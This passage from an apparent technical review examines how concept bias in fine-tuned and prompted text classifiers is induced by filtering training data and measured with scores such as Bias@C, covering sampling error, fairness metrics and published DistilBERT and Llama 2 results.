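The shoe reviews allow a harsher design because two of their concepts lean towards opposite labels. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, filtered a version of the data from Zhou and colleagues so that positive training reviews went with colour and negative ones with size. In their test sets, a positive review goes with colour with probability p, and a negative review goes with size with the same probability. They made 11 kinds of test set, varying p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

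If every training review follows this pattern, a model can fit the labels perfectly by distinguishing colour from size, without learning anything about opinions. Zhou and colleagues filter less strictly. Their food set still contains 180 positive and 420 negative reviews that do not mention food, and a classifier needs the writer's opinion to tell those apart. Their biased prompts for GPT-3.5 are closer to the design of Ng and colleagues, because the examples with the concept all have one label and the rest all have the other. The balanced prompts use both labels equally often in each half, with and without the concept.

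The main strength of the design is that p varies across test sets. In a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with p = 0.8, 80 of the positive reviews are associated with colour and 80 of the negative ones with size. If the remaining 20 of each are associated with the other concept, the rule "colour means positive, size means negative" gets 80% right. The rule's accuracy always equals p, from 100% at p = 1 to 0% at p = 0. A classifier that responded only to the writer's opinion would score about the same on every test set, so the slope of accuracy against p indicates how much a model depends on the two concepts.

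This interpretation depends on what the remaining reviews mention, which Ng and colleagues do not say. If they mention neither colour nor size, the rule does not apply to them, and p = 0 means that the cue is absent, not reversed. The results suggest that the cue was at least partly reversed. An ordinary reward model fell to 31% accuracy on its worst test set, while random scoring achieved 49%. A missing cue should only reduce a model to guessing, so accuracy that far below chance requires a misleading cue.

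Ng and colleagues also don't say how they treated reviews that mention both concepts. "The red is lovely but they run small" mentions colour and size, and assigning it to either one would weaken the link. They don't report how many reviews remained after filtering, either.

The design also changes two concepts at once, so a model's failure when the link is reversed doesn't show whether it associates colour with praise, size with complaints, or both. Both links also follow the direction of the original data. A training set that tied colour to negative reviews and size to positive ones would test whether the model learns the links equally well in either direction. If it learned these opposite links less readily, part of the apparent bias would probably come from associations it already had.

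### Choosing concepts by mutual information

Kocak and colleagues choose which concepts go into the training set and which go into the test set, so they do not need to strengthen the link for any single concept. They rank concepts by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept C, which a text either mentions or does not, and a label Y, the standard definition is:

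I(C; Y) = sum over all pairs (c, y) of P(c, y) × log [ P(c, y) / (P(c) × P(y)) ]

This is the pointwise mutual information from the previous section, averaged over all combinations of concept and label. It is zero if the concept and the label are independent. For the original 1,000 reviews, the four terms are:

I(food; label) = 0.150 − 0.073 − 0.092 + 0.141 = 0.126

This is also the drop in average loss in the earlier example when the classifier knew whether a review mentioned food. The measure can therefore be used to compare the other designs. In the example, it rises to 0.29 after Zhou and colleagues' filter and to 0.42 under a literal reading of Wang and colleagues. Two equally common labels tied perfectly to two concepts, as in Ng and colleagues' training set, would give 0.69, the maximum for two labels.

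Kocak and colleagues use a shorter formula that, for each concept, sums over the labels but includes only the texts that have the concept. For food, this keeps the first two terms and gives 0.077. The shorter sum equals the share of texts with the concept times a measure of how far their labels depart from the overall mix. A concept can therefore score low because its labels are close to that mix or because it is rare.

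If labels are evenly split overall, a concept that occurs in 1% of reviews, all of them positive, scores 0.0069. A concept that occurs in 40% of reviews, 60% of them positive, scores 0.0081. The rare concept predicts the label perfectly when it occurs but ranks lower, so selecting the lowest scores does not guarantee a balanced test set.

Their procedure for IMDB and Yelp has these steps:

1. GPT-4o gives each review a one-word concept label, as described earlier.
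2. The researchers calculate the mutual information between each concept and the label.
3. Reviews from the k highest-ranked concepts form group A, which they split into a training set and an ordinary test set.
4. Reviews from the k lowest-ranked concepts form group B, a second test set that stands in for data from a different source.

Group A has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews overall, but individual concepts within it are skewed toward one label, so some must lean positive and others negative. Group B is supposed to have equal numbers of both labels for every concept. A low rank doesn't ensure this, so Kocak and colleagues presumably balanced the labels in a further step, but they do not describe one or state k.

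In the other three studies, a review has every concept it mentions. Here each review has only a one-word label, and a review labeled "plot" may also discuss the acting at length. Some texts in group B therefore probably mention concepts that are lopsided in group A.

### What else changes along with the bias

Besides changing the link between concept and label, filtering shrinks the training set. In the example, the filter of Zhou and colleagues removes 8% of the reviews, and the filter of Wang and colleagues, read literally, removes 18%. A smaller training set can lower accuracy even if the classifier learns no shortcut. Both filters also change the overall label shares, which can lead a classifier to favour one label on every review, whatever its subject.

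The amount of deleted data also depends on how imbalanced a concept originally was. If 204 of the 400 food reviews were positive instead of 320, Zhou and colleagues' filter would delete 196 reviews instead of 80. The filter therefore changes balanced concepts the most and barely affects one that was already 99% positive. Zhou and colleagues do not report the size of their filtered sets, so a small increase in bias for some concept could mean either that the model learned little of the shortcut or that the filter had little to remove.

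Filtering can also change how the concept's absence relates to the label. In the original example, 30% of the reviews that don't mention food are positive. Removing negative reviews that mention food leaves that share unchanged, but removing positive reviews that don't mention food reduces it to zero. A classifier trained on the data left by the second filter could become biased mainly through what it learns from reviews that don't mention food.

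One result suggests that these side effects matter. After Zhou and colleagues filtered CeBaB on food, DistilBERT's accuracy on reviews that do not mention food fell from 69.5% to 61.2%, although the filter presumably left such reviews in the training set. The drop could be due to the loss of training data, the shift in label shares, a shortcut in which the model treats the absence of food as evidence for a negative label, or a combination of these.

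Lost knowledge is the effect of filtering that is hardest to distinguish from a shortcut. The deleted food complaints probably contained most of the training examples of words like "soggy", "bland" and "overcooked". A classifier trained without those complaints may misjudge one about soggy breading because it has not learned how diners complain, and a food shortcut would produce the same error. Pre-training should reduce this problem because it includes such words in ordinary text, but fine-tuning would no longer teach the model how they relate to the labels.

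Concepts also occur together. Many people who complain about a meal also complain about the waiter, so deleting negative food reviews deletes many negative service reviews. In the filtered data, mentions of service would be stronger evidence of praise, as would "table", "menu" or any other sign that the review is about a restaurant. A classifier that learned to associate restaurants with praise would appear to have a food bias, even if it gave food itself no special weight.

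Kocak and colleagues' design avoids the problem with label shares because the labels in group A are balanced, but it changes the subjects between training and testing. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB was 88.5% on the ordinary test set and 78.8% on group B. The lower accuracy on group B could mean that the model relied on shortcuts from group A. It could also mean that the concepts in group B are harder to judge, or that people express opinions about them in words that are rare in group A.

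Group B may also fail to trigger the shortcut it is meant to reveal. If a model has learned to treat humour as a sign of praise, it should make errors on negative reviews that are humorous. A test set made entirely of other concepts contains few such reviews, so accuracy on group B measures how well a classifier handles new subjects more than how much it relies on any particular concept.

### Controls that would isolate the bias

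None of the four studies compares its filtered set with a set made by deleting the same number of texts at random. For the filter of Zhou and colleagues, this control would delete 80 random negative reviews, of which about 13 on average would mention food.

| Training set | Food, positive | Food, negative | No food, positive | No food, negative | Total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
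| Original | 320 | 80 | 180 | 420 | 1,000 | 9.3 |
| Food complaints deleted | 320 | 0 | 180 | 420 | 920 | infinite |
| 80 negative reviews deleted at random | 320 | 67 | 180 | 353 | 920 | about 9.3 |

The control has the same size and label shares as the filtered set but keeps the original set's odds ratio, the measure of imbalance introduced earlier. If a classifier trained on the filtered set is more biased than one trained on the control, neither the amount of data nor the label shares can explain the difference. Researchers would need to repeat the random deletion and the training several times, because two models can differ by chance.

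Under the literal reading of Wang and colleagues, the control would delete 180 positive reviews at random, leaving about 205 positive reviews with food, about 115 without, and all 500 negative reviews.

Random deletion doesn't solve the problem of lost knowledge, since the control still contains 67 food complaints and the filtered set contains none. A training set without any food reviews would be a useful addition. A classifier trained on it could not learn what food complaints look like, but it also could not learn to associate food with praise. If it mislabelled as many food complaints as the classifier trained on the filtered set, lost knowledge would be enough to explain the errors. The comparison is only fair if both sets have the same size and label shares, so the researchers would have to shrink the filtered set to match.

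A cleaner experiment would keep every total fixed and change only how concepts and labels are paired. The 1,000 reviews contain enough texts in each group to build the following sets.

| Link between food and praise | Food, positive | Food, negative | No food, positive | No food, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Partial | 120 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Complete | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

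Each set has 320 reviews, of which 160 mention food and 160 are positive, so a rise in bias from one row to the next could not come from the number of texts, the label shares or how often food occurs. The partial set is particularly useful because it keeps 40 food complaints, so the classifier can still learn what they look like. Two thirds of the data go unused because the rarest kind of review, the food complaint, limits the size of the balanced set. This would be a minor problem for the 70,117 shoe reviews but could be a serious one for CeBaB. Concepts that occur together with food, such as service, would still need a check, since fixing the totals for food does not fix theirs.

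The design of Kocak and colleagues lacks a test set with the same concepts as group A but equal numbers of both labels for each concept. A drop in accuracy from the ordinary test set to this one would suggest that the lopsided labels were responsible, because the concepts stay the same. Any further drop on group B would reflect the change in concepts.

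## Measuring bias separately from accuracy

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on a concept, because it pools correct answers across labels and subjects. To measure that reliance separately, Zhou and colleagues compare accuracy in four groups of test texts: positive and negative, each with and without the concept. Suppose a review classifier has the following accuracies.

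| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mention food | 98% | 80% |
| Do not mention food | 92% | 90% |

When a review mentions food, the classifier does better on praise and worse on complaints, as it would if it treated food as a sign of praise.

### Accuracy on balanced test sets

If the test set had the same make-up as the 1,000 training reviews in the earlier example, 80% of the food reviews and 30% of the others would be positive. Accuracy would be 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 = 94.4% on the food reviews and 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 90 = 90.6% on the rest. The classifier would seem to handle food reviews better, but only because most of them are positive, the label it favours.

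Zhou and colleagues therefore balance the labels before they calculate accuracy. Acc@C is accuracy on label-balanced texts that mention the concept, and Acc@NoC is accuracy on label-balanced texts that don't. With two labels, each is the average of two accuracies from the table:

Acc@C = (98 + 80)/2 = 89

Acc@NoC = (92 + 90)/2 = 91

They balance the texts by downsampling, which means deleting texts at random from the larger class. With 320 positive food reviews and 80 negative ones, this discards 240 reviews. Averaging the accuracies on the two classes gives the same expected result and uses every review, so it is less noisy.

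Zhou and colleagues credit this kind of "robust accuracy" to Chew and colleagues, who used it for single words. Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. RoBERTa classified 95.7% of test reviews correctly when they were filtered in the same way, but only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews that contained at least one of the words. Accuracy alone was enough to expose the shortcut in that experiment, but it often isn't enough to expose weaker ones.

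### How Bias@C is calculated

The first step is to find the concept's effect on accuracy for each label, by subtracting accuracy without the concept from accuracy with it:

effect on positive texts = 98 − 92 = 6

effect on negative texts = 80 − 90 = −10

Bias@C is the first effect minus the second, so here it is 6 − (−10) = 16 percentage points. A score above zero means the classifier leans towards positive when a text mentions the concept, and a score below zero means it leans towards negative.

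Acc@C and Acc@NoC differ by only 2 points in this example, because the gain on praise offsets most of the loss on complaints. The same two effects produce both results:

Acc@C − Acc@NoC = (effect on positive + effect on negative)/2 = −2

Bias@C = effect on positive − effect on negative = 16

Solving these equations gives the two effects from published scores. For music in IMDB reviews, Zhou and colleagues report a Bias@C of 12.07 for DistilBERT, although Acc@C is less than 3 points below Acc@NoC. Mentioning music must have raised accuracy on positive reviews by about 3.4 points and lowered it on negative reviews by about 8.7.

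The averages can hide only a limited amount of bias. Accuracy on positive reviews without food is 92%, so a mention of food can raise it by at most 8 points. If Bias@C were 40, accuracy on food complaints would have to fall by at least 32 points, and Acc@C would be at least 12 points below Acc@NoC. This is why accuracy alone was enough to detect the shortcut that Chew and colleagues planted. When a classifier is weak, accuracy on one label can rise further and offset a larger fall on the other. After Zhou and colleagues filtered BoolQ on history, DistilBERT had a Bias@C of 50.63, although its accuracies were close, at 57.37% and 55.22%.

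Bias@C also has a simpler interpretation, which Zhou and colleagues don't give but which follows from their definition. In a label-balanced set, the classifier predicts positive for the positive texts it gets right and the negative texts it gets wrong. The rate of positive predictions is therefore:

with food: (98 + 20)/2 = 59%

without food: (92 + 10)/2 = 51%

Writing P and N for accuracy on positive and negative texts, the rate is (P + 100 − N)/2. Subtracting the rate without the concept from the rate with it cancels the 100s and leaves half of Bias@C:

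Bias@C = 2 × (positive rate with the concept − positive rate without it)

A Bias@C of 16 means the classifier predicts positive 8 points more often when a text mentions food, even though exactly half the texts in each set are positive. The score can range from −200 to 200, so 16 is a smaller bias than it may seem.

### What changes with five labels

For datasets with more than two labels, Zhou and colleagues take each pair of labels, subtract the effect on the lower label from the effect on the higher one, and average the differences. With five labels, the average covers ten pairs. Their printed formula has a notation error, since its divisor would be zero for labels 0 and 1, but they describe the score as an average over all label combinations, so the intended calculation is clear.

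The average simplifies. Label 4 is the higher member of four pairs, so its effect counts +4. Label 3 is the higher member of three pairs and the lower member of one, which gives +2. The same count gives 0 for label 2, −2 for label 1 and −4 for label 0. Dividing by ten produces a formula that does not appear in the paper:

Bias@C = 0.4 × (effect on label 4 − effect on label 0) + 0.2 × (effect on label 3 − effect on label 1)

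The bias score leaves out the middle label, so a classifier could give every lukewarm food review the top rating and still score zero, as long as its other predictions were the same with and without food.

The score can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a mention of food makes a classifier move a fifth of the mildly positive reviews from label 3 to label 4 and changes nothing else. Accuracy on label 3 falls by 20 points, so Bias@C is 0.2 × (−20) = −4. This suggests a lean towards negative, although every changed prediction became more positive. This happens because the formula depends only on whether each prediction is exactly right. The problem doesn't arise with two labels, because the true label then determines the direction of any error.

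A better measure for ordered labels might be the difference in average predicted label between balanced texts with and without the concept. In the example it would be +0.04 of a label, which has the right sign. With two labels coded 0 and 1, it equals half of Bias@C.

The range also shrinks with five labels, from ±200 points to ±120. The scores for shoe reviews and CeBaB are therefore on a different scale from those for IMDB, Yelp and BoolQ, but Zhou and colleagues average them together for some results.

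### When a score of zero is uninformative

A classifier that labels every text positive is right on all positive texts and wrong on all negative ones, whatever their subject. Both effects are therefore zero, and so is Bias@C. A classifier that guesses at random also scores zero, apart from chance variation. Ng and colleagues used a randomly scoring reward model for comparison, and it had the lowest Bias@C of all the models they tested.

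Partial guessing also reduces the score. If the classifier in the example replaced half its predictions with coin flips, its four accuracies would be 74%, 65%, 71% and 70%. Bias@C would fall from 16 to 8, although the remaining predictions would depend on food just as much as before. A method that only makes a model less accurate can therefore appear to reduce its bias. One method that Wang and colleagues tested lowered Bias@C for music in IMDB from 13.49 to 2.86, but Acc@C also fell, from 73.98% to 55.73%. Some of the apparent improvement could be due to worse predictions.

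Very accurate classifiers have a similar problem. If mentioning food makes a classifier more likely to predict positive, this raises Bias@C only by correcting errors on food praise or adding errors on food complaints. The improvement on praise can't exceed the error rate on praise that doesn't mention food, and the loss on complaints can't exceed the error rate on complaints that mention food. If a classifier gets 2% wrong in every group, its Bias@C is therefore at most 4 points. It may still have learned a strong association between food and the positive label, but one that almost never changes its prediction because the rest of the review makes the label clear. The same association could cause many more errors on shorter or vaguer reviews.

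The score also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or final predictions. Zhou and colleagues define an unbiased model in terms of the probability of the correct label, but then interpret that quantity as accuracy. If a mention of food raises a complaint's probability of being positive from 5% to 40%, the predicted label stays negative and accuracy does not change. Calculating the same score from average probabilities would detect this shift.

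A Bias@C of zero can be the right result even when accuracy differs between the groups. Suppose a classifier gets 97% of positive and 95% of negative food reviews right, compared with 92% and 90% of other reviews. Both effects are 5 percentage points, so Bias@C is zero. The food reviews may be easier, perhaps because diners express opinions more bluntly, and the classifier doesn't lean towards either label. Bias@C is designed to ignore such a difference. But the classifier fails Zhou and colleagues' condition, which requires each effect to be zero. With two labels, a classifier meets that condition only if Bias@C is zero and Acc@C equals Acc@NoC.

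### When a nonzero score is misleading

Food reviews may be harder to classify for only one label, and that does affect Bias@C. A classifier that ignores food might get 95% of clear reviews right but only 65% of reviews that mix praise with complaint. If half the food complaints are mixed and all other reviews are clear, its accuracy is 80% on food complaints and 95% in the other three groups. Bias@C is then 15, almost the same as in the first example, even though this classifier doesn't rely on food.

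Ravuru and Srivastava allow for this when they screen for shortcuts. Their screening test resembles one half of Bias@C. It takes texts that contain a feature but whose true label isn't the one usually associated with it, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the feature. In the first example, the classifier calls 20% of the food complaints positive, compared with 10% of other complaints. With 1,000 reviews in each group, the difference is more than six standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Ravuru and Srivastava still treat such a result only as a reason to run their editing test, because something else about the texts may cause the errors.

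Errors in the concept labels, by contrast, usually lower the score. If a tenth of the texts marked as mentioning food don't mention it, and a tenth of the unmarked ones do, each group contains texts that belong in the other. Assuming these mistakes are equally common for both labels and unrelated to the classifier's errors, the measured Bias@C is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true one, so a true score of 16 would be measured as 12.8. If the mistakes are concentrated in texts that are hard to classify, the measured score could be too high or too low.

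### Sampling error

Bias@C combines four accuracies, each of which comes with its own sampling error. If the true accuracy in every group is p and the groups contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ texts, the standard error is:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄) ]

With 4,000 test texts split evenly into four groups and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the score is √(0.09 × 4/1,000) = 0.019, or about 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points on either side of the score, so an unbiased classifier could easily score 3 points by chance.

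Uneven groups increase the error because the smallest group contributes the most to the sum. If the 4,000 texts had the same proportions as the earlier training reviews, only 320 would be food complaints, and the standard error would be 2.3 points. If a concept appeared in 10% of the texts and four fifths of those were positive, only 80 complaints would mention it. The standard error would then rise to 3.9 points, even if the other texts were evenly split.

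The next table applies the same reasoning to the test sets of Zhou and colleagues. It uses accuracies close to DistilBERT's and assumes equal group sizes, so the true errors are probably larger. For five labels, it uses the weights derived above.

| Dataset | Test texts | Labels | Assumed accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoe reviews | 8,000 | 5 | 57% | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
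| IMDB | 4,000 | 2 | 90% | 1.9 | ±3.7 |
| Yelp | 4,000 | 2 | 95% | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| CeBaB | 2,000 | 5 | 72% | 2.8 | ±5.6 |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | 2 | 60% | 4.4 | ±8.6 |

Zhou and colleagues tested their remedies on concepts with a Bias@C above 1 point. This threshold is less than one standard error on every dataset in the table, so some of the chosen concepts may have had no bias to remove. Choosing concepts for their high scores also favours those that scored high by chance, so the chosen concepts' average score would fall after retraining even if the remedies did nothing.

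Wang and colleagues may have had much smaller test groups. For IMDB reviews that do not mention music, they report accuracies of 77.78%, 68.89% and 88.89% for three models. These match 35, 31 and 40 correct answers out of 45, which suggests a group of 45 reviews or a small multiple of that. The accuracies for Yelp reviews that do not mention price (59.26%, 97.22% and 94.44%) likewise fit a group of 108. This is an inference from rounded percentages, but a large group would rarely produce such a match by accident. If 90 reviews did not mention music, split evenly between the labels, they alone would add a standard error of nearly 9 points to the comparison. The ordinary reward model's score of 13.49 for music would then be weak evidence of bias.

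### Variation between training runs

A larger test set reduces sampling error but can't show how much the score depends on the particular training run. Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the output layer and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. One may rely on food more than the other does, and only repeated training can show how much that reliance varies.

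Zhou and colleagues reported no repeated runs or confidence intervals for their fine-tuned models. For GPT-3.5, they averaged results over three sets of example reviews but didn't give the spread. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs in an experiment on flattery, but they mention neither intervals nor repeats for their concept bias results. Chew and colleagues averaged three runs. Ng and colleagues were the most thorough of the four, reporting means and standard errors over eight trials.

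The missing repeats matter most for small differences. Zhou and colleagues found that Bias@C for food in Yelp rose from 3.42 to 3.93 after filtering, which is well within sampling error and could also be due to variation between training runs. The increase from −0.71 to 14.94 for food in CeBaB is too large for the sampling errors in the table to explain.

### Worst-group accuracy and fairness measures

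Researchers who study spurious correlations often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups that each pair a label with a feature. In the first example, it is 80%, the accuracy on food complaints. Ravuru and Srivastava used 16 groups for a set of online comments, pairing each of two labels (toxic or not) with each of eight demographic identities that a comment might mention.

Worst-group accuracy helps identify who would be worst served by a classifier, and a model that guesses can't do well on it. But it doesn't distinguish bias from general weakness. A classifier that gets 80% right in every group has the same worst-group accuracy as the one in the example, and no measured bias. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low. If 16 groups each had 100 texts and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 73% on average.

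The "worst-case accuracy" of Ng and colleagues is the lowest accuracy over their 11 test sets. It can be well above the accuracy of the worst group, because each test set can mix easy and hard groups.

Two measures from fairness research also apply if mentioning the concept is treated like membership in a protected group. Equalised odds requires that, for each true label, the classifier predict positive equally often in both groups. With two labels, this means the concept must have no effect on accuracy for either label. This is Zhou and colleagues' condition applied to final predictions, and it closely matches the consequence of invariance that Veitch and colleagues derived. One common summary is the larger of the two gaps between groups, which is 10 points in the first example. Unlike Bias@C, it also counts cases where the concept raises accuracy on both labels.

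Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in the two groups, regardless of the true labels. On a label-balanced test set, the gap between these rates is half of Bias@C, as shown above. On ordinary data, the gap can be misleading. If 80% of food reviews and 30% of the others are positive, a perfect classifier has a gap of 50 points, and closing it would require misclassifying some reviews.

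The table compares the measures for the classifiers discussed so far and two extreme cases. The four accuracies are for food praise, food complaints, other praise and other complaints, in that order. Demographic parity uses the 80% and 30% shares of positive reviews.

| Classifier | Four accuracies | Acc@C | Acc@NoC | Bias@C | Worst group | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
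| Perfect | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| First example | 98, 80, 92, 90 | 89 | 91 | 16 | 80 | 10 | 47.8 |
| Same, half coin flips | 74, 65, 71, 70 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 8 | 65 | 5 | 23.9 |
| Always positive | 100, 0, 100, 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food reviews easier | 97, 95, 92, 90 | 96 | 91 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 44 |
| Ignores food, but food complaints are harder | 95, 80, 95, 95 | 87.5 | 95 | 15 | 80 | 15 | 48 |
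| Always positive if food is mentioned | 100, 0, 92, 90 | 50 | 91 | 98 | 0 | 90 | 65.4 |

The classifier that ignores food looks about as biased as the first example when measured by Bias@C. It has the same worst-group accuracy and does worse on equalised odds. These measures are all calculated from the same four accuracies, so none of them can show why the classifier makes more errors on food complaints.

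### High accuracy on a fake-news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a case where nearly perfect accuracy hid a shortcut. The corpus, widely used to train fake-news detectors, contains 21,417 genuine articles from one news agency and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the labels correspond to publishers as well as to truthfulness.

Fine-tuned DistilBERT reached an F1 score of 0.9993 on a random test split. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that really are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. But a classifier given only each article's subject tag scored a perfect 1.000, because genuine and fake articles never shared a tag. Removing the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered a simple word-based classifier's score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Without its 1,000 most heavily weighted words, that classifier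 still scored 0.926. The shortcut was evidently spread across each publisher's whole style, much as a concept can be expressed in many wordings.

Verma then trained DistilBERT on articles with some subject tags and tested it on articles with others. F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles with the training tags but only 0.26 on articles with the new tags. This drop is hard to interpret, partly because only 12% of the articles with new tags were fake, compared with 46% in the random split. The accuracies for each label are clearer. The model identified 99.9% of the fake articles, and its average accuracy over the two labels was 61.3%, so it must have labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake.

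If "fake" is the positive label and the new tags are the concept, Bias@C is about 77 points, because the model made almost no mistakes on the familiar tags. The result was consistent across five training runs, with a mean F1 of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.02. But the tags differ in topic, publication and time of collection, so we can't tell from this test which of these the model relied on. When Verma split the articles by date instead, DistilBERT scored 0.992, probably because the publishers' styles had hardly changed.

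### What a sound report contains

The most useful results to publish are the accuracy for every combination of label and concept and the number of texts in each group. Readers can then calculate all the measures above and judge the sampling error. With five labels, a full table of true and predicted labels is better, because accuracy alone doesn't show the direction of the errors.

Researchers can easily obtain a confidence interval for Bias@C by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing texts at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Verma used 2,000 such samples for the fake-news scores. When comparing two classifiers, researchers should draw the same texts for both and calculate the difference in Bias@C each time. Separately, they should repeat the training with different random seeds and report the spread of scores, not just the average,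 because the repeats are meant to measure how much the scores vary between runs.

Researchers also need a baseline that accounts for how difficult the texts are to classify. If a classifier has a Bias@C of 15 after training on data where food carries no information about the label, then a score of 16 after training on biased data is hardly evidence of a shortcut. The relevant result is the 1-point change, and its uncertainty interval probably includes zero. A score of 16 is much stronger evidence when the baseline is close to zero. Researchers can then edit the texts to test whether the mention of food itself changes the predictions.

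Verma recommends testing how well a classifier does using only information that should not determine the label, as with the subject tags. For concept bias, this would mean predicting the label from the concept marks alone, which requires no neural network. On the earlier 1,000 reviews, the food rule alone labels 74% correctly, so a fine-tuned model with 75% accuracy might have learned very little about opinions.

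## What has been measured in fine-tuned and prompted models

Most of the published figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned DistilBERT and Llama 2 and prompted GPT-3.5. All three models are old, though people still fine-tune DistilBERT. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT and Llama 2 for three passes through the data, using 16 reviews per step and a learning rate of 0.00002 for DistilBERT, and 32 reviews per step and a rate of 0.0002 for Llama 2. For each concept, they compared a model trained on the original data with one trained on the set they had filtered for that concept.

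The table gives Bias@C for ten of the twelve review concepts. The filter deleted praise for size and for service in Yelp, which should push those scores down. It deleted complaints for the other concepts, which should push their scores up.

| Concept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, filtered | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
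| Colour (shoes) | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| Music (IMDB) | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Service (Yelp) | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Price (Yelp) | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Food (CeBaB) | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Service (CeBaB) | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| Ambiance (CeBaB) | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

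### DistilBERT before and after filtering

Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models show a clear concept bias even on the original data. For DistilBERT, the evidence comes mainly from the music and style concepts. The scores for all three CeBaB concepts are below 1 point in absolute value. Given the sampling errors estimated earlier, Yelp food is the only other concept with a score distinguishable from zero, and only narrowly.

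The filtered data provide much better evidence. Nine of the ten scores moved in the direction of the filter, with large shifts of 13.6 points for colour, 15.7 for food in CeBaB and 13.4 for service in CeBaB. The scores for size and Yelp service, where the remaining training reviews were all negative, changed from positive to negative. Both versions of the model were tested on the same kind of reviews, so a difference in difficulty between food complaints and other complaints can't explain these shifts, although the loss of training examples still could.

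Music is the exception, since its score fell from 12.07 to 8.25 when it should have risen. The fall is probably noise, because two independent scores on IMDB would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The scores for Yelp food and style also changed little. Music, Yelp food and style were the three concepts whose labels were already uneven in the original data, so the filter had less to delete and small changes were expected. The scores for the other seven concepts all changed by at least 5.9 points.

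Filtering also lowered accuracy. Averaged over the twelve concepts, Acc@C fell from 79.38% to 74.31%, while Acc@NoC fell only from 78.08% to 76.56%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the drop is specific to texts that mention the concept. That seems right on the whole, but the drop varied widely between datasets. Acc@C fell by about 12.9 points in CeBaB, 5.6 in the shoe reviews, 1.2 in IMDB and 0.7 in Yelp, so CeBaB accounts for more than 60% of the average drop. CeBaB has the fewest training reviews of the four, and a model trained on it has the least data left when a filter removes some of them.

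The most extreme result comes from BoolQ, the small set of yes/no questions. After Zhou and colleagues filtered it so that every question mentioning history had the answer "yes", DistilBERT's Bias@C rose from 5.21 to 50.63. The published accuracies imply that a mention of history raised accuracy on "yes" questions by about 23 points and lowered it on "no" questions by about 27. For the concept "country", where the questions left after filtering all had the answer "no", the score fell from −1.22 to −18.90.

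A concept bias of 50.63 is not typical, because DistilBERT had learned very little about how to answer these questions. Even with the original training data, it got about 60% of them right, where guessing gets 50%. It therefore had hardly any competing evidence to outweigh the shortcut. In a Yelp review, by contrast, the writer's opinion is usually obvious.

### Why Llama 2 changed less

Filtering moved Llama 2's scores by an average of 2.2 points in the expected direction over the ten concepts in the table, compared with 6.8 for DistilBERT. Llama 2's score for Yelp food barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.64. The scores on the original data don't show that Llama 2, the larger model, is less biased. Over all twelve concepts, their average size is 3.6 points for Llama 2 and 3.5 for DistilBERT, and Llama 2 has the higher score for style.

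Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. With two labels, a classifier has the largest possible bias when all its errors on texts with the concept are on one label and all its errors on the other texts are on the opposite label:

largest possible Bias@C = 2 × [(100 − Acc@C) + (100 − Acc@NoC)]

On the Yelp food reviews, Llama 2 had an Acc@C of 98.80% and Acc@NoC of 98.30%, so its score could not have exceeded 5.8 however lopsided its errors were. This limit matters when comparing models. For music in IMDB, DistilBERT's score of 12.07 is 31% of its maximum, and Llama 2's score of 5.35 is 36% of its own. Llama 2 made fewer mistakes, but they leaned towards positive about as much as DistilBERT's did.

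Neither model is close to perfect accuracy on CeBaB, so a ceiling can't explain the results there. Filtering on food raised DistilBERT's Bias@C by 15.7 points and Llama 2's by 0.6. Llama 2's accuracy still fell, from 75.57% to 65.09% on reviews that mention food and from 74.01% to 61.96% on those that don't. A food shortcut should reduce accuracy more on reviews that mention food, so the drop looks more like an effect of losing training data or changing the label proportions. With five labels, Bias@C also ignores the middle one, so it could have missed part of a shortcut.

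Two other explanations are hard to separate. Llama 2 is far larger than DistilBERT and was trained on far more text, which may help it recognise a complaint about food even if the fine-tuning data contained none. But Zhou and colleagues also used LoRA only for Llama 2. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models learn less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and also forget less. A model that learns less from its fine-tuning data should pick up less of any shortcut in it.

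Training Llama 2 both ways on the same filtered reviews would show which explanation matters more. Zhou and colleagues did not do this. They used only LoRA, citing limited budget and computing resources.

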